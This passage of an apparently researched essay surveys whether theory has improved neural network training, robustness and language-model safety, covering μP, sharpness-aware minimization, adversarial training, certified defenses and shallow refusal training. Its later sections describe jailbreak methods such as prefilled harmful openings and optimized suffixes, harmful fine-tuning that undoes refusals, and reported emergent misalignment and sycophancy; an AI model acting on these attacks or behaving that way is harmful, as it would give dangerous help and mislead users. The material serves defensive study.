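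Yang and colleagues admitted that their theory didn't explain why the best training settings, such as the learning rate, should stabilize at a much smaller width than the loss. Copying the learning rate from a small network to a large one works only if the best rate is nearly the same for both, even though their losses must differ for the large network to be useful.

Theorists have since made some progress. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Noci and colleagues found in 2024 that μP keeps the curvature of the loss consistent across widths. Training has been found to become unstable when the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, so networks with similar curvature can tolerate similar rates. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best rate approaches a fixed value above zero as the width grows, but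 only for deep linear networks. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out that copying the rate may still work poorly at realistic widths, because this convergence could be too slow.

Experiments on language models have been harder on the theory. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, tested its central assumption, which concerns how strongly a change in a layer's weights affects the layer's output:

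relative change in output = alignment ratio × relative change in weights

The theory assumes that the alignment ratio grows with the square root of the width, so the weights in a network four times as wide should change by half as much, in relative terms, to have the same effect. When Kosson and colleagues trained language models, the ratio depended on width at the start but soon fell to about 1 at every width. For most of training, wide and narrow networks therefore needed the same relative change.

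Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. One common version gradually cancels the learning-rate reduction that μP prescribes, and learning rates copied well in long runs only with that version. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly works as a warmup, meaning gentler updates at the start, and they could largely replace it with a stronger explicit warmup. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise reports that μP's benefit appears mostly early in training.

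Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*. They tested all 16 combinations of four differences between μP and a standard setup. Nearly all the benefit came from a higher learning rate in the embedding layer, which turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers. Raising only that rate in the standard setup removed the instabilities and made copying training settings from small models to large ones work about as well as with μP.

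The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kalra and Barkeshli's standard setup already reduced the hidden layers' learning rate in proportion to width, so their comparison couldn't test the reduction that Kosson and colleagues question. Their result also partly supports the original theory. Yang and colleagues had warned that lowering the learning rate for the whole network would leave word embeddings almost untrained in wide models. Yang and colleagues were right that layers need different rates, but wrong about how the hidden layers behave over a long training run.

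Developers began using μP before theorists had settled this question. Kosson and colleagues report that many openly documented language models have used versions of it, and suspect that some commercial ones do something similar. But the best learning rate doesn't always carry over. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes an architecture in which it didn't until researchers designed new scaling rules, and reports that copying the rate between networks of different depths is still unsettled. Since the assumptions behind μP fail in ordinary training, developers who change the architecture or the length of a run still have to check that copying works.

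### Do flat minima generalize better?

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is meant to improve accuracy on new inputs rather than prevent failed runs. It is based on an idea from the 1990s. If the loss on new data is a slightly shifted version of the loss on the training data, the shift should raise the loss less for a solution in a wide, flat valley than for one in a narrow valley.

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned this into a training method. Instead of minimizing the loss at the current weights, SAM minimizes the highest loss within a small distance ρ of them:

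choose w to minimize the maximum of L(w + ε), where the length of ε is at most ρ

Suppose a narrow valley has the loss 50w² and a flat one has the loss 0.5w² + 0.01. The narrow valley has the lower minimum (0 rather than 0.01). But within a distance of 0.1 from the bottom, the loss reaches 0.5 in the narrow valley and only 0.015 in the flat one, so sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) steers training toward the flat valley. In practice, each step first moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This takes two gradient calculations instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation per step.

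Foret and colleagues report that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and several fine-tuning tasks. When some training labels were wrong, SAM did about as well as methods designed for that problem.

A basic problem with the theory is that a network's sharpness can change without any change in what the network does. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct value of ab is 1. The weights a = 1, b = 1 and the weights a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same output for every input, including new ones. But if b rises by 0.1, the squared error for an input of 1 is 0.01 in the first network and 1 in the second, so the second looks 100 times sharper in that direction.

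*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, tested measures of sharpness that don't have this flaw on many networks, including modern transformers and fine-tuned models. Sharpness predicted generalization poorly and was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper networks did better under distribution shift. Also in 2023, Wen, Li and Ma described simple networks for which some of the flattest solutions generalize badly, yet methods like SAM still find solutions that generalize well.

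So SAM's gains are real but don't confirm the theory that inspired it. A developer also can't infer from a trained network's sharpness that it will be reliable on new inputs.

### Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's constrained connections

Two Chinese companies have recently described methods for keeping the training of very large models stable. In July 2025 one of them, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2, a language model with about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion at a time. Moonshot trained it with Muon, an optimizer that lets a model learn more from the same amount of data than the usual optimizer does. But Muon caused problems in attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier word matters. Attention multiplies a "query" by a "key" to get a score for each pair of words. In a test on a smaller model, the highest scores soon passed 1,000, and scores that large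 can make the loss spike or training diverge.

Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the highest score in each attention head after every training step. If it is above a limit of 100, the method shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys:

multiply both sets of weights by √(100 / highest score)

If the highest score is 400, both sets shrink by half, which brings the score back to 100. Moonshot reports that it trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) without a single loss spike. The scores stayed at the limit for about the first 30% of training, then fell below it without help.

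QK-Clip is only weakly theory-based. Moonshot's engineers saw attention scores grow in an experiment and designed a cap, which required simple algebra but no theory of learning. They also did not repeat the trillion-parameter run without the cap, so the absence of loss spikes is strong evidence that the full recipe works but weaker evidence about QK-Clip alone.

*mHC* (2025) describes a method from DeepSeek that relies more on mathematics. Most large networks have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output so that the original signal can pass through unchanged. An earlier design, hyper-connections, replaced this single path with several parallel streams and let the network learn how to mix them at each layer. This improved performance, but the signal no longer had a path that kept it unchanged. It passed through one mixing table after another, and nothing kept their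 combined amplification near 1, so small excesses could multiply, as they do with badly chosen starting weights. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the mixing tables together could amplify a signal about 3,000 times, and the loss jumped after roughly 12,000 steps.

DeepSeek's researchers required every mixing table to contain no negative numbers and to have rows and columns that each add up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones. For example, the table

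0.7  0.3
0.3  0.7

turns streams with values 1 and 5 into streams with values 2.2 and 3.8. The total is still 6, and neither new value lies outside the original range. Multiplying two such tables always gives another table of the same kind, so the limit holds at any depth. To save time, DeepSeek's software enforces the rule only approximately, and the largest amplification was about 1.6 instead of 3,000. The model trained without the jump in loss and scored higher than the unconstrained version on most of the reported tests. With four streams, the method added 6.7% to the training time of an ordinary network.

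This method comes closer to a guarantee than the others. The researchers could prove before training that exact tables of this kind can't amplify the signal, whatever the network learns. But the proof covers only the mixing between layers, so other parts of the network can still become unstable. The evidence also comes mainly from DeepSeek itself.

### Does steadier training make a model safer?

The experiments behind these methods measured how fast the loss fell, how accurate the network was on standard tests and whether the training run failed. They didn't test whether a model gives truthful answers, refuses dangerous requests or stays within its instructions.

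A model can behave badly even when its training went as planned. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it learned the task well but also became misaligned. OpenAI's sycophantic update to the same model resulted from the scores used in training, and a more stable optimizer would have raised those same scores more reliably. Stable training doesn't solve underspecification either. D'Amour and colleagues found it in 50 image classifiers that used batch normalization and all trained successfully.

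Simon and colleagues, who argue for a theory of deep learning, similarly separate its practical benefits from its value for safety. They count hyperparameter transfer among the practical benefits, along with faster training and better use of computing power.

More dependable training could still help safety indirectly. Developers who find a dangerous flaw can retrain a model more cheaply if they know the new run will succeed, although the same savings also help them build more capable models. It would be more valuable if they could study a small model's behavior and apply the results to a large one, as they do with learning rates. The success of μP gives little reason to expect this. Copying a learning rate is useful because the best rate settles at a small width, while the network's outputs keep changing as it gets wider. A small model can therefore share a large model's best settings and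 still give different answers, including to requests that matter for safety.

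## Have theory-based changes made networks more robust?

A network is robust if it stays accurate when someone deliberately alters its inputs or when the inputs come from a different source than its training data, which is called distribution shift. Stable training doesn't make a network robust. Theorists have proved robustness guarantees for large networks, but only for small changes to an input. Distribution shift usually involves changes that are larger and harder to define, and methods based on the most ambitious theory about it have done no better than ordinary training in careful tests.

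### Small changes that fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gives the wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a picture of a panda but gives another answer for an altered copy that people can't tell from the original. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They had expected networks to ignore such changes, since an imperceptible change can't turn one object into another. Altered pictures that fooled one network also tended to fool others, including networks that had a different number of layers or were trained on different examples. An attacker may therefore be able to fool a network without having access to it.

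Early explanations blamed overfitting and the nonlinear functions inside networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a network's score for "panda" is just a weighted sum of the picture's color values. An attacker who wants to raise the score increases each value by a small amount ε where its weight is positive and decreases it by ε where its weight is negative. Then

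change in score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 color values. If every weight has a size of 0.05 and ε is 8/255 (about 0.03), the score changes by about 4.8. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.09.

This explanation led to a fast attack and a remedy. The attacker calculates how the loss depends on each color value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. As a remedy, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on pictures altered in this way, which reduced its error on the test set. The explanation may be incomplete, however. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures until a network misread them, labelled them with the network's wrong answers and trained a new network on the result. The new network was still fairly accurate on ordinary pictures.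 This suggests that some of the patterns an attacker exploits are real clues to what a picture shows, even though people can't see them.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss after an attacker has altered every example as harmfully as the rules allow:

choose θ to minimize the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a picture, y for its label and δ for the change. In the usual test on CIFAR-10, δ can't change any color value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Sharpness-aware minimization has the same form, but it searches for the worst nearby weights instead of the worst nearby input.

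Nobody can find the worst δ exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximation. Aleksander Madry and colleagues established the standard one in 2017. For each picture, training starts from a small random change and takes several gradient steps that raise the loss, cutting back any color value that goes over the limit. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. With ten such steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The method makes networks harder to fool, but it can't guarantee that they will resist every change within the limit, because the search can miss the worst one.

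RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, tests networks with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. In April 2026 the top network on CIFAR-10 was still the best one from Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 study. Wu, Song and colleagues report a slightly higher score for a network that wasn't in the ranking (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, 2025).

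| CIFAR-10 classifier | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues (own test) | 95.8% | 75.0% |

Adversarial training has raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from zero to about three quarters. But CIFAR-10 is a very easy dataset, with only ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the most robust network on RobustBench classifies about 43% of pictures correctly under attack, and 75% of ordinary pictures.

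Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of the altered pictures correctly. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 pictures that had fooled their best network, and the estimate assumes that people would get all the others right. The estimate also favors people because the attack was designed to fool the network. The team judged 727 pictures invalid because they had changed so much that they no longer fit their labels. Without those pictures, the network's accuracy is 79.5% and the estimate for people is about 96%.

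More computing power probably won't close this gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to hundreds of training runs and predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, close to their estimate of human accuracy. Even with unlimited training images, they expect reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

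Making networks more robust also tends to lower their accuracy on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the adversarially trained networks were 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and the changes that the attacker could make. The best networks on CIFAR-10 lose much less accuracy than the average, probably because they train on hundreds of millions of synthetic pictures as well as the 50,000 real ones.

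### Defenses that fail against better attacks

Attacking a network gives only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, and that limit falls when someone finds a better attack. RobustBench lists several examples, including MeanSparse, a filter that its developers added to Bartoldson and colleagues' network after training. With the filter, the network scored 75.3% against AutoAttack, apparently a new record, but a better-adapted attack lowered this to 73.1%, slightly below the network's score without the filter.

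Another defense was based on Lyapunov's theory of stability, which describes when a system settles again after a disturbance. It scored 71.3% against AutoAttack, but 64.2% when testers used pictures they had altered to fool the network on which the defense was built. That original network scores 66.6% on RobustBench, so the theoretical addition seems to have made the network easier to fool and harder to test. Four other published defenses on RobustBench's list score below 2%.

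This record is a reason to be careful with newer claims. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, for a network that includes randomness in its calculations. The test used a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random runs per step. The result will be important if independent attackers can't lower that figure, but randomness can hide a weakness by making it harder for an attack to find a useful direction.

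### Guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing was a response to this cycle of defenses and better attacks. It gives a guarantee for an individual picture, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved it in its strongest form. The method has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every color value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (on a scale where color values run from 0 to 1).
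2. Run the network on every copy and count the answers. The most common answer becomes the answer of a new, "smoothed" classifier.
3. Use the counts to calculate a lower limit on p_A, the probability of the most common answer, and an upper limit on p_B, the highest probability of any other answer.
4. Calculate the certified radius R, the distance within which no change to the picture can alter the smoothed classifier's answer:

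R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 99% of a normal distribution lies below 2.326 standard deviations and 1% lies below −2.326. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, then

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in their color values. A distance of 1 allows one value to change from black to full brightness, or 1,000 values to change by 8 steps out of 255 each. If the network were less consistent, with p_A at 0.6 and p_B at 0.4, the radius would be only about 0.13.

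The proof puts a limit on how much an attacker could gain by moving the picture. Moving it also moves the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the answers can't change too abruptly. Cohen and colleagues worked out which network would lose the most votes for a given move. In the example above, a move of distance 1 could reduce the share of copies with the original answer from 99% to about 63%, which is still a majority. At a distance of 1.16, the share could fall to 50%, and the guarantee ends.

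The theorem assumes nothing about the network. Whatever people don't understand about the network affects the result only through p_A and p_B, which they can estimate by counting. The guarantee therefore comes from a theory of random noise rather than a theory of deep learning. The radius is useful only if the network can recognize noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on pictures with added noise.

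The best ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct and certified on 49% of the test pictures. It classified 67% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with about 76% for the same architecture with ordinary training. At a radius of 3, the best classifier was certified on 12% of pictures and correct on 44% of ordinary ones. Certifying a picture took 110 seconds and used 100,000 noisy copies of it, and each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A prediction without a certificate needed far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds.

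Certified accuracy has risen considerably since then. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71% at a radius of 0.5 by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before passing the picture to an existing classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the same approach with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ordinary pictures. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues report still better certified results in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). They noticed that the diffusion model misestimates the noise, leaving pictures slightly different from the classifier's training data, so they trained the classifier on the worst of these errors. All this progress came from better networks, since the guarantee still uses the 2019 formula.

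A radius of 0.5 is also small. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 color values. If an attacker spreads a change of 0.5 evenly over them, each value moves by only a third of a step on the scale from 0 to 255. The usual attack test on ImageNet allows each value to move by 4 steps, 12 times as much.

### Proofs about the network itself

Smoothing replaces a network with a vote over its outputs on noisy copies of the input. Formal verification leaves the network unchanged and proves statements about it for every input in a chosen region. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which was too big for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other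 aircraft and its speed, and selects one of five pieces of advice, ranging from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that could check statements about these networks. One statement was that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved many statements and found inputs that disproved others.

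Exact checking is hard because of the function that replaces negative values with zero. Each unit is either "on" and passes on its sum, or "off" and outputs zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can check it quickly. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of states. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as networks grow.

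Verification programs avoid checking most of the combinations by calculating limits on each unit's sum. Suppose a unit's sum is 2a − b, and for the inputs being checked, a is always between 1 and 2 and b is always between 0 and 1. The sum must then lie between 1 and 4, so the unit is always on and the program can ignore half of the remaining combinations. If the sum could be positive or negative, the program may have to split the problem in two. The limits are usually looser for wider input regions and deeper networks, so the program has to split the problem more often.

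In 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods could verify networks of about 100,000 units at most, and only if their training had limited what they could learn. Today's programs can sometimes prove that small changes to a particular picture won't affect a much larger network's answer, and they can attempt this even for VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still call verification an open problem, and the ACAS Xu networks remain among the competition's benchmarks. The programs can also be wrong. The organizers give 10 points for a correct result and deduct 150 for an incorrect one, but they often don't know the right answer in advance.

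Designers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this can make it much less accurate. One such network on RobustBench is provably robust on 32% of CIFAR-10 pictures when each color value can change by up to 8 steps, the usual limit, but it classifies only 45% of unaltered pictures correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues' network does far better on both altered and unaltered pictures, but its robustness has not been proven.

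For small networks that control a machine, verification provides evidence close to what aviation regulators ask for with other software. But it proves only the properties that people specified. For example, a verified ACAS Xu network can still give wrong advice if a faulty sensor reports the wrong distance.

### Looking for stable causes

Robustness to small changes is little help when a hospital buys a new type of camera, because almost every color value may change at once. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a theory-based method for handling such distribution shifts, called invariant risk minimization. A network may learn to recognize cows by the grass around them, since most cows in its training pictures stand in fields. But the connection between grass and cows varies from place to place, unlike the connection between a cow's shape and the label "cow". Developers with data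 from several environments, such as different farms or hospitals, can therefore look for features whose relationship to the label is the same in all of them.

More precisely, they look for an internal representation on which one final classifier is the best possible in every environment. The training loss is the sum, over environments, of

loss + λ × (gradient of the loss with respect to the final classifier)²

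The gradient for an environment is zero if the final classifier is already the best one there. Otherwise, the gradient is larger and adds a penalty whose strength depends on λ.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on colored handwritten digits, with one label for low digits and another for high ones. A digit's shape indicated the correct label 75% of the time in every environment. Its color indicated the correct label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Because color was the better clue in both training environments, a network trained the ordinary way relied on it and scored about 17% in the test environment. However, the best way to use color differs slightly between the two training environments, which the penalty can detect. A network trained with invariant risk minimization scored about 67% there.

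This was a striking success, but the problem had been designed to fit the theory. Two of the method's four inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, then ran a much harder test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a common set of experiments covering seven datasets and nine training methods. They found that ordinary training, when implemented carefully, performed as well as the best specialized methods. Much of the apparent progress had come from differences in architectures, datasets and how researchers chose their settings.

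How developers choose settings matters because they don't have data from the environments where their network will later be used. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the test environment, invariant risk minimization was on average about 10 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training on the colored digits. The advantage almost disappeared when they used only data from the training environments. They concluded that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings.

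Later theory helps explain the disappointing results. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a simplified linear model, invariant risk minimization can fail unless there are more training environments than misleading features. Developers rarely have data from more than a few environments, and a photograph can contain many misleading features. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests another reason. When training minimizes the loss plus a penalty, it may lower the penalty but leave the loss higher, which can reduce accuracy in both familiar and new environments.

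Stable causes may still make better clues, but this evidence shows that the idea hasn't yet led to a method that reliably beats careful ordinary training.

### Retraining only the last layer

A more successful change came from examining what networks had already learned. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, studies networks that rely on misleading clues. Researchers made one of its datasets, Waterbirds, by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. In the training pictures, 95% of water birds appear over water and 95% of land birds over land. A network trained on them often mistakes a water bird on land for a land bird.

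Kirichenko and colleagues found that such a network had learned to recognize both birds and backgrounds. The activity just before the last layer contained good information about the bird, but the last layer gave too much weight to the background. They therefore retrained only the last layer, on a small set of pictures in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. This takes very little computation because the last layer is a simple classifier, much like the probes that interpretability researchers train.

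The measure of success was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination the network handles worst. Retraining the last layer raised it from about 75% to 93% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men, it rose from about 47% to 88% in recognizing blond hair. Average accuracy fell by about four percentage points on each dataset. The results were close to those of a leading method that needs group labels for all the training data, while retraining the last layer needs them only for the small set.

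Here, knowledge of a network's internals led to a repair that took little compute and clearly worked. But developers could make it only because they already knew which clue was misleading and could collect balanced examples. The method also can't recover a feature that the network never learned, and it doesn't guarantee robustness to unanticipated shifts.

### Why the guarantees don't extend to language models

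A certified radius guarantees that an answer won't change, not that it is correct. If the smoothed classifier mislabels a picture, the wrong label can also have a large radius. This matters more for a language model, because many of its worst failures happen without an attacker. When GPT-4o became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, it gave disturbing answers to ordinary questions. A proof that small edits to those questions wouldn't change the answers would not have made the answers any safer.

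Small edits are also the wrong way to describe attacks on a language model. Adding "not" to an instruction barely changes the text but should change the reply, while the right reply may stay the same after a complete rewording. Attackers can write whatever they like, and the jailbreak that hid a dangerous word in the initials of other words looked nothing like the plain request. Even if an attacker could replace only five words, anywhere in a 100-word prompt, with 50,000 words to choose from, there would be more than 10³¹ possible prompts.

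Verification has a different problem, which is that it requires an exact statement of the desired behavior. The designers of ACAS Xu could write one in terms of five input numbers and five possible pieces of advice, but developers can't do this for a language model's replies, let alone for an agent that takes hundreds of actions on a computer. Scale is also an obstacle. Exact proofs are already difficult for networks thousands of times smaller than today's language models, and smoothing can take 100,000 runs to certify a single input.

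Bartoldson and colleagues may be too pessimistic in suggesting that it may be impractical, or impossible, to make large general-purpose models robust. They base this on the lack of a strong defense for even CIFAR-10, but guarantees for a narrower task are possible. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a procedure called erase-and-check to detect harmful requests that have a string of text added to the end. It deletes the last word or part of a word, then the last two, and so on up to a fixed limit, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. The procedure is certain to catch the altered request if the filter would have caught the original and the added text is no longer than the limit. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter misses even without the added text, or anything the model says.

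## Has understanding of their internals made language models safer?

Developers can't yet prove how a language model will behave, but they can look for the cause of a particular fault and change the training to remove it. Researchers have tried this with weak refusals, emergent misalignment and invented facts. Most of their repairs worked in experiments, though nearly all of these used fairly small models with public weights. Some of the diagnoses also came from a model's outputs or from general statistics, not from an understanding of its internal activity.

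### Refusals that last only a few words

Safety training teaches a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that this training had mostly changed the first few words of replies in two open models, Llama 2 and Gemma. They call this shallow safety alignment.

To measure it, they took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer already written, and compared each model before and after safety training. At every token (word or part of a word) of the answer, they calculated how much the two versions disagreed about what should come next:

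difference = sum over possible next tokens of p × log(p / q)

Here p is a token's probability after safety training and q is its probability before. If there were only two possible tokens and training raised the probability of one from 10% to 90%, the difference would be about 1.76, while a rise from 50% to 60% would give 0.02. In both models the difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterward.

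A simpler test supported this. Without safety training, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", only 2.1% were harmful. Training on ordinary text already makes a model likely to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can succeed on standard tests just by making the model start one.

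The danger is easier to see if we split the probability of a harmful answer in two:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Suppose safety training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The model will then give the harmful answer less than once in 1,000 tries. But if an attacker can get the model past the opening, the probability rises to 0.9.

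Qi and colleagues think ordinary training data encourage this shortcut. People who write example replies have no reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. When training scores the model's own replies instead, the model soon begins almost every reply with a refusal, so training rarely penalizes what it would write after a harmful opening.

To fix this, they supplied the missing examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model to refuse 256 harmful requests. In half of the training examples, the refusal came after between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original replies to keep it useful. The table shows how often three kinds of attack produced a harmful answer.

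| Attack | Original chat model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply already begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply already begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Specially optimized text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated tries with different sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The retraining made the model only slightly less helpful. In a general test of helpfulness, a judge preferred its answers to those of an older model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before the retraining. But the attacks weren't designed to get around the new training, and many defenses of image classifiers failed once attackers adapted to them. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their defense may fail in the same way.

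They also used the diagnosis to protect models during fine-tuning. Just six training steps on harmful examples had raised the chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and those steps changed the first few tokens most. Their remedy multiplies the usual gradient at each position by a weight:

weight = 2σ(−β × log(new probability / original probability))

The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strictly training protects each token position. The paper used a β of 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 for later tokens. If fine-tuning has already made a token ten times as likely as before, its weight is about 0.02 in the second to fifth positions and 0.89 after them. Training can therefore keep changing the body of the reply but barely changes the opening.

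After full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time with the ordinary method and 4.6% with the constrained one. The constraint also made Llama 2 learn grade-school mathematics less well (37.4% correct instead of 41.7%), but Gemma showed no such loss on the same task. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose this method on its customers. The method can't protect a model with public weights, because an attacker can use ordinary fine-tuning instead.

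Shallow safety training has remained a problem since Llama 2 was released in 2023, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) still treats it as the standard case. The paper's method presents training examples in a planned order. On average across three models, it suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did.

Qi and colleagues worked from output probabilities, so none of this required looking at a model's internal activity. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined this activity and reports that it contains a clear signal of harmfulness even deep into a harmful reply. The signal is easiest to read if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. So a model may keep writing a harmful answer even though a simple probe of its activity could identify the answer as harmful.

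### Steering a model while it trains

Internal signals like this one can also influence training. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activity that correspond to character traits such as malice or sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method for finding them needs only a written description of the trait. A program uses the description to produce one set of replies that show the trait and another set that don't. As with other steering directions, the vector is the difference in the model's average activity between the two sets.

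Developers can measure a model's activity along this direction to see whether the model is drifting toward the trait. They can also subtract the direction from a trained model's activity, which weakens the trait but can make the model less capable.

When fine-tuning on data that would cause an unwanted trait, the Anthropic researchers added the trait's vector to the model's activity during training and removed it afterward. With the vector added, training no longer has to change the weights to produce the trait. Suppose flawed data would push a model's average activity 2 units toward malice. If the trainers supply those 2 units themselves, the model can fit the data without making that shift, and when they stop, its activity returns to roughly where it was. In tests on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this method limited the unwanted traits and preserved general ability better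 than correcting the finished model did.

Helena Casademunt and colleagues took the opposite approach in the same year with concept ablation fine-tuning. They looked for directions that represented unwanted concepts, partly with sparse autoencoders, and removed those directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning so the model couldn't use them to fit the data. They tried this on the insecure-code training that causes emergent misalignment and reported about a tenth as many misaligned answers, with no drop in performance on the coding task. Their models had up to 32 billion parameters.

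These are among the clearest cases of interpretability leading to a safer model, because both methods work without changing the training data. They would be most useful to developers who don't know that their data contain a problem, but those developers would still have to guess which trait to guard against, or recognize the dangerous direction among many harmless ones. Both groups tested their methods mainly on faults they had introduced deliberately, so we don't know how much the methods would help with the faults of a commercial model.

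### Why guessing pays

Inventing facts is a more ordinary fault, and researchers have found both an internal mechanism and a theorem that help explain it. Lindsey and colleagues traced some of Claude's invented facts to features that wrongly signaled that the model knew the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove that training would produce such errors even if the training data contained no mistakes.

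They connect writing answers with the easier task of judging them. Take a mixture in which half the answers are valid and half are wrong answers chosen at random. Call an answer valid if the model would write it with a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. The share of answers that this rule misjudges is the misclassification rate, and

rate of false answers ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − calibration gap

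The calibration gap measures the difference between the total probability the model gives to answers that pass the rule and those answers' share of the training data.

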